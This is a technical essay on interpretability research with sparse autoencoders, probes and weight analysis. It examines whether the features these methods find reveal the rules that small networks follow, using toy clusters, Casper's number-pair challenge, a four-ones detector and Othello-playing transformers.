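Even if a latent passes these tests, its boundary may come from the type of SAE used. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every encoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged, and that an SAE tends to miss concepts that don't fit that assumption.

Their argument starts from the region of activation space in which a latent is active. With a ReLU encoder, a latent with encoder weights w and offset c is active when w·h + c > 0, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU regions have the same form. Such a latent can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. In a TopK SAE, a latent is active when its pre-activation is among the k largest, which gives regions shaped roughly like pyramids with their tips at a common point. TopK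 therefore works best for concepts that lie in different directions. It also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

To test the first assumption, Hindupur and colleagues made clusters of points in a plane, some far from the centre and some close to it. A straight line could separate an outer cluster from the rest, but not an inner one. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. A latent that covered three equally large clusters would score exactly 0.5 on each, because it would activate on every member of the cluster, but only a third of the points that activated it would belong to that cluster. The SAEs did in fact give similar latents to three of the clusters. TopK scored somewhat poorly on both kinds of cluster, and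 about equally on each.

In the second test, five clusters in 128 dimensions varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance within a cluster only when k was larger than the number of dimensions the cluster varied along. The other SAE types used more latents for the more complex clusters.

The researchers also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. It perfectly identified both the inner and the outer cluster. It also perfectly identified parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower. But SpaDE also makes an assumption, that distance separates the concepts, and it sometimes split one cluster into several. All of these F1 scores are for single latents. A group of ReLU latents could still separate an inner cluster by enclosing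 it with their flat boundaries, so the SAE may contain the information even when no single latent isolates it.

The inner clusters are a clear case of merging in the dictionary, because their activations differ but the shape of the encoder's regions puts them under one latent. Adding more latents of the same type wouldn't remove the limit on any single latent. If two variants share a latent in a ReLU SAE, it therefore helps to train a different type of SAE and check whether they still share one.

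The shape of the region where a latent is active can also prevent it from covering all the variants that the network treats alike. If a ReLU latent is active at two points, it is active everywhere on the straight line between them. This is another reason an SAE would have needed separate latents for the high and low values that share a class if Casper's digit network had stored its number on a straight line.

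## From features to rules: networks whose labelling rule is known

Even if an SAE's latents pass all the tests in the previous section and match features that the network really uses, we may still be unable to state the rule by which the network labels its inputs. In Casper's digit network, two correctly identified detectors could easily have suggested the wrong rule. Three more networks with known rules show where the difficulty lies. Researchers used principal components and resampling to study a network that labels pairs of numbers, the signs of the weights to study one that looks for four consecutive ones, and SAEs and linear probes to study one that predicts moves in a board game.

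### Pairs of numbers: two filters and a program

Casper's second challenge used a one-layer transformer that assigns a label of 0 or 1 to each pair of whole numbers x and y from 0 to 112. The transformer gives each number its own embedding vector, so nothing in the input indicates that 30 comes after 29. An attention layer gathers information about both numbers into one 128-dimensional activation, and 1,024 ReLU neurons process the result. The network labels 98.6% of the 12,769 pairs correctly.

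Casper later published the program that produced the labels. It computes a score in four steps:

1. Start with the remainder of ⌊x^1.5⌋ after division by 8, minus 5, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.
2. Add 3 if x² < 200√y.
3. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
4. If the score is now below −3 and y < 133 − x, add 5.5.

The label is 1 if the final score is at least 0, and 0 otherwise.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not use an SAE here either. They first fixed the attention at its average over all pairs, and the network still gave its usual answer 92.9% of the time. With fixed attention, the activation that reaches the neurons is a simple sum:

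h = k + A(x) + B(y)

Here k is constant, and A(x) and B(y) are vectors that depend only on x and only on y, respectively. Principal component analysis showed that two directions in h largely separate the classes. Along each direction, h is the sum of one number for x and one number for y, and comparing this sum with a threshold gives a yes-or-no filter. The neurons combine the two filters with AND, so the label is 1 only if both give a yes. Four lists, with one entry per number, are enough to write down both filters. Together, the filters reproduce 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers and 91.5% of the full network's.

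The two researchers tested this account by causal scrubbing, as they had with the digit network. They replaced h's values along the other 126 principal directions with values from random pairs. They also replaced values along the two important directions when doing so would not change the result of the AND. For example, if one filter's condition is not met, the AND is false whatever the other filter's value. With all these replacements made together, the full network's performance was still about 94%.

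Nothing in the four lists looks like a power of 1.5 or a remainder. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the pattern of labels in compressed form and filled the gaps by interpolation. They could not read the program from the network because the network had not learned it. They didn't consider this a failure, because they wanted to explain the network and did not expect the program to improve their predictions of its behaviour.

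Casper accepted the solution with a reservation, because the challenge had asked for the program. Casper thought that if networks often label new points by interpolating from nearby ones, researchers should not assume that networks contain compact programs. We may learn little about the subject such a network was trained on, even from an excellent explanation of it. Casper also wanted to know why the network made mistakes only near the curved class boundaries but reproduced the irregular stripes caused by the remainder so well.

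The embeddings probably explain the stripes. The remainder depends on x alone, so the network can store its effect in each number's embedding, as a list of 113 entries, without computing the formula. The curved boundaries depend on x and y together, so such a list can't store them directly.

Even a network with no errors would not show which formula was used, because any other formula that gives the same 113 remainders would have produced the same training data. The labels do not even determine the remainders. If the remainder is 5, the score after step 3 is 0, 3, −2 or 1, depending on which of the two conditions hold. If it is 6, the score is 1, 4, −1 or 2. In each of the four cases, either both scores are negative or neither is, and step 4 never applies. Replacing every remainder of 5 with 6, or every 2 with 3, would therefore not change the label of any of the 12,769 pairs.

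### A second explanation of the same network

A later post, *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, argues that the network does contain a coherent algorithm. The post examines the labels one row at a time, where a row is a fixed x with every possible y. The label changes at most twice in each row. Four of the 1,024 neurons match 98.7% of the network's answers when everything else that feeds the output is set to zero. One pushes entire rows towards label 1, and another pushes only the right-hand part of a row towards label 1. The other two push the left-hand or right-hand part towards label 0. Adding these effects at suitable strengths gives all the row patterns in the data.

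On this account, the network has learned the pattern of each row but places the label changes inaccurately. Linear classifiers trained on the activation after the attention layer recovered x every time, but y only 78% of the time. The network made no mistakes in rows with a single label and tended to make more in rows with two changes than in rows with one. This partly answers Casper's question about the curved boundaries. The author suggested in a comment that the row patterns might be a real algorithm while the positions of the changes come from interpolation, so the two descriptions can both be true.

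Casper found the case for this structure compelling and said the two projects had produced "fairly different pictures for the same process". The author was not certain that the new account was right, but noted that if it was right and the first was wrong, causal scrubbing had failed to expose the error.

Some inputs could help decide between the two accounts. If each of the two filters rises or falls steadily as y increases, each passes only the inputs on one side of a cut-off, so their AND can give label 1 only on a single unbroken stretch of a row. For x = 19, Casper's program gives label 1 for y from 0 to 3, label 0 from 4 to 51, and label 1 again from 52. Two such filters can't produce this row, but the four neurons can. If the network labels such rows correctly, the simple version of the two-filter account is incomplete.

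### Four ones in a row: one label, many positions

The features are much closer to the rule in a network from *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025). The network has one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons and a single output, and was trained to detect whether a string of 128 bits contains four consecutive ones. The label does not depend on where the run occurs. Each training string had six ones within a stretch of eight bits, and about half of the strings contained a run of four. After training on 10,000 strings, the network labelled about 99% of new strings correctly.

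Instead of training an SAE, the researchers looked for features in the signs of the weights:

1. Keep only the neurons with a positive output weight, which count as evidence for a run.
2. For each of the 125 positions where a run could start, list the kept neurons whose weights on those four bits are all positive. This list is the position's code.
3. Given a new string, compute the activations of the hidden neurons. Report a run at a position if every neuron in its code is active enough, using a threshold calculated from the weights.

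A neuron with a weight of 1 on four bits and an offset of −3 computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 3), which is positive only if all four bits are 1. Most trained neurons with positive output weights instead have several groups of four positive weights at different places along the string, so one active neuron isn't enough to locate the run. But the full code usually identifies its position, because a code contains about 13 neurons on average and two codes share only two or three of them. Every neuron in a code has a negative offset, as an AND requires.

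The researchers repeated this with 50 trained networks and tested each on 2,000 new strings.

| | False alarms | Missed runs | Exact set of positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 0.7% | 1.7% | not part of the output |
| Codes | 6.8% | 7.7% | 82.6% |

The codes therefore predict with over 92% accuracy whether a string contains a run, although training never rewarded the network for reporting a position. The figure for exact positions is slightly inflated because about half of the strings contain no run, so their correct set of positions is empty. The false-alarm rate implies that the codes give the exact set for about 72% of the strings that do contain a run. Many errors are near misses. For example, five ones in a row contain two runs of four, and the codes sometimes identify only one.

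Runs at bits 10 and 90 activate different sets of neurons, and the network merges them at the readout, where positive output weights turn both into evidence for the same answer. An SAE with enough latents would probably have one for each position and none for "four ones anywhere". Someone who interpreted a single latent would describe it as "ones at bits 10 to 13", which is correct but far from the rule. To see the rule, we have to notice that every position has such a latent and that they all push the output towards the same answer.

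Adler and colleagues recovered a complete formula from the weights in a simpler task. They divided 16 yes-or-no inputs into eight pairs and trained a network to output 1 if both members of any pair were 1. To find the pairs, they took the absolute values of the first layer's weights and matched each input with the one whose weights correlated most strongly with its own. When the training set was large enough for the network to generalise well, this almost always gave the correct formula. But they knew in advance that the formula consisted of pairs, which limited the possibilities to the 2,027,025 ways of dividing 16 inputs into eight pairs, while nobody trying to recover Casper's program had such a definite list of candidates.

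The formula in the weights can also differ from the one behind the labels. When the researchers trained networks on an AND of ORs, they expected the first layer to compute the ORs. Instead, it detected pairs in which both inputs were 0, and the output treated any such pair as evidence against the label. With two pairs, this is the equivalence

(a or b) and (c or d) = not [(not a and not b) or (not c and not d)]

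Both sides agree on every input, so no test of the network's answers could show which form it uses. Only the weights could.

### Othello: board features that probes find and an SAE misses

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the enclosed discs change colour. Researchers trained OthelloGPT, a small transformer, to predict the next legal move from a list of earlier moves, without giving it the board. Linear probes can still recover the state of the board from its activations, especially if they classify each square as empty, "mine" or "theirs" from the point of view of the player to move.

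In early 2024 a team tested whether an SAE would find these board features without labels. There are 192 of them, three for each square. The team trained its own OthelloGPT, and probes detected 180 of the features with an AUROC above 0.9, all except those for the four central squares. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the feature scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The team trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on the 512-dimensional activations after the sixth layer. Only nine features had an SAE latent that detected them with an AUROC above 0.9. All nine concerned whether a square was empty, which is comparatively easy to work out because a square stays empty until someone plays there.

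Readers questioned the quality of the models. The team's OthelloGPT had an error rate of 5% when predicting legal moves, compared with 0.01% for the original. The SAE may have needed more training, and its encoder and decoder shared weights. After the team gave them separate weights and included earlier layers, the count rose from nine to 33. But another group used the original OthelloGPT with SAEs of several sizes and reported sixth-layer results very similar to the first ones. A poor OthelloGPT is therefore unlikely to be the main cause.

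A different objection was that the team had decided in advance which features to expect. Near the end of the network, only the legality of moves matters for the output, so the state of a single square may no longer be a natural unit. The sparsity penalty also favours latents for combinations, as in the experiments with coloured shapes. One latent was most active when five neighbouring squares in a column were all white, and less active when those in the next column were. The team replied that the choice of features was the point of the test. Probes had shown that the network contained features people can understand, and the SAE had missed most of these while finding other interpretable ones.

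He, Ge and colleagues (2024) report a contrasting result in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a smaller Othello model, with six layers and 128 dimensions, and found latents for every type of feature that earlier probes had detected. Latents for the state of individual squares appeared in the middle layers, and latents for legal moves in the last. The two results are compatible because He and colleagues counted types of feature, not squares, so a handful of latents for board squares would be enough to include that type. They also trained a separate dictionary on the output of each attention and neuron layer, whereas the other team used the running total of all the layers so far. A feature may be easier to isolate where the network first computes it.

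Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, help explain how an SAE can miss most squares and still contain the board. They trained over 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and scored them in two ways. Coverage is the average F1 score of the best latent for each square and colour. For reconstruction, they labelled each latent with everything it indicates with at least 95% precision, then rebuilt the board from the labels of all active latents.

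| Best result on Othello | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on OthelloGPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 |

A latent for five white discs in a column shows why the scores differ. Whenever it is active, all five squares are white, which helps reconstruction. But each square is often white when the other four are not all white, so the latent is a poor detector of any one of them and adds little to coverage. The SAE on the random network reconstructed the board badly, so most of the 0.95 reconstruction score reflects what OthelloGPT learned.

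Coverage may be better than the table suggests. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that the published scoring method divides by all 192 features but leaves out the 64 for empty squares, so the highest possible score is 0.667. If that applies to the 0.52 in the table, the average over the features actually scored is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above that maximum, so it would then have to come from a different calculation. Newer kinds of SAE have not clearly done better. Bussmann and colleagues found that their Matryoshka SAEs scored about the same as older types on these board-game tests, and somewhat worse when many latents were active.

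### Different rules can share the same features

Even a perfect set of board features would not tell us how to play Othello. "My disc is on C3" describes a position, while a rule says which moves are legal there and what they change. A small example shows how wide this gap can be. Suppose a network receives two bits, a and b, and its training data contain only three of the four possible inputs:

- 00, with label 0
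- 01, with label 1
- 10, with label 1

The labels fit the rule "at least one bit is 1" (OR) and also the rule "exactly one bit is 1" (XOR). Let the hidden layer have two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b), n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Two networks can share this hidden layer and differ in only one output weight. The first computes D = n₁ − ½, and the second computes D = n₁ − 2n₂ − ½. Both assign label 1 whenever D is positive.

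| Input | In the training data | n₁, n₂ | D in the OR network | D in the XOR network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | yes | 0, 0 | −½ | −½ |
| 01 | yes | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 10 | yes | 1, 0 | ½ | ½ |
| 11 | no | 2, 1 | 1½ | −½ |

The hidden activations of the two networks are identical on every input, including 11, so an SAE trained on one would work equally well on the other. It would correctly give 01 and 10 the same latents, because both networks merge these inputs. But the merging doesn't tell us which rule either network follows, because their outputs differ only on 11.

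We could also use the output weight of n₂ to predict the network's answer to 11, but not to learn which rule produced the labels. Since n₂ is 0 on all the training data, training never changes its output weight (unless it shrinks all weights), so the answer to 11 depends on that weight's random starting value. Even if 11 were in the data with label 0, "exactly one bit is 1" and "the number of ones is odd" would agree on all four inputs, so we would need a third bit to separate those two rules.

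In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) found much the same situation in trained networks, using linear probes and interventions but no SAE. They invented variants of Othello and trained transformers on a mixture of games. One variant has the same starting position and legal-move test as the classic game, but a move changes the colour of only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line. The two games therefore agree when a move encloses one or two discs in a line. When it encloses three, the classic game changes them all, while the variant leaves the middle one unchanged.

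The transformer trained on both games used nearly the same board features for each. In the early and late layers, the probe directions for the two games had a cosine similarity of about 0.95. Directions from one game's probes worked almost as well in the other game for changing the colour of a disc in the activations. Someone who had found only these features could not have told which game the network was predicting.

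A small group of components in the fourth and fifth of the network's eight layers influenced which game's moves it predicted. Their activity reflected which squares would differ between the two games. The test used sequences that were still legal in both games and measured how the network divided its predictions among moves that were legal in only one. The classic game's share was 48% before steering. Steering the components in one direction raised it to 68%, and steering them in the other lowered it to 1%.

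When Chawla and colleagues disabled these components, the probability the network gave to valid moves fell only from 99.9% to 96.4%. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. Accuracy on a test set made up mostly of positions where the games agree would barely reflect this change.

Conversely, a network can separate inputs that the rule treats as the same. Two Othello openings can lead to the same board, after which the same moves are legal. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which an OthelloGPT trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. They conclude that accurate board probes and nearly perfect predictions of legal moves do not rule out memorised statistics.

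They therefore looked for the rules themselves in the original OthelloGPT, which had been trained on random legal games. Linear probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe also classified illegal moves by whether they were on an occupied square, enclosed no discs, or would have been legal only for the opponent, and its accuracy was 78%. But the researchers needed the rules to label the probes' training data. A method without labels measured how far the activation moved from one turn to the next, since illegal moves tended to produce unusually short steps. Its AUROC for illegal moves was 0.68 on the activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the best of eight kinds of SAE. This method can flag a suspicious move without identifying which rule it broke.

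To choose between candidate rules, we have to write them down and look for an input on which they disagree. In the four-ones experiment, nearly every training and test string had exactly six ones. "A run of four ones" and "a run of four ones, and at least six ones in total" therefore fit those strings equally well, and 99% accuracy on them isn't evidence for one rule over the other. The two rules disagree on a string with four consecutive ones and no others.
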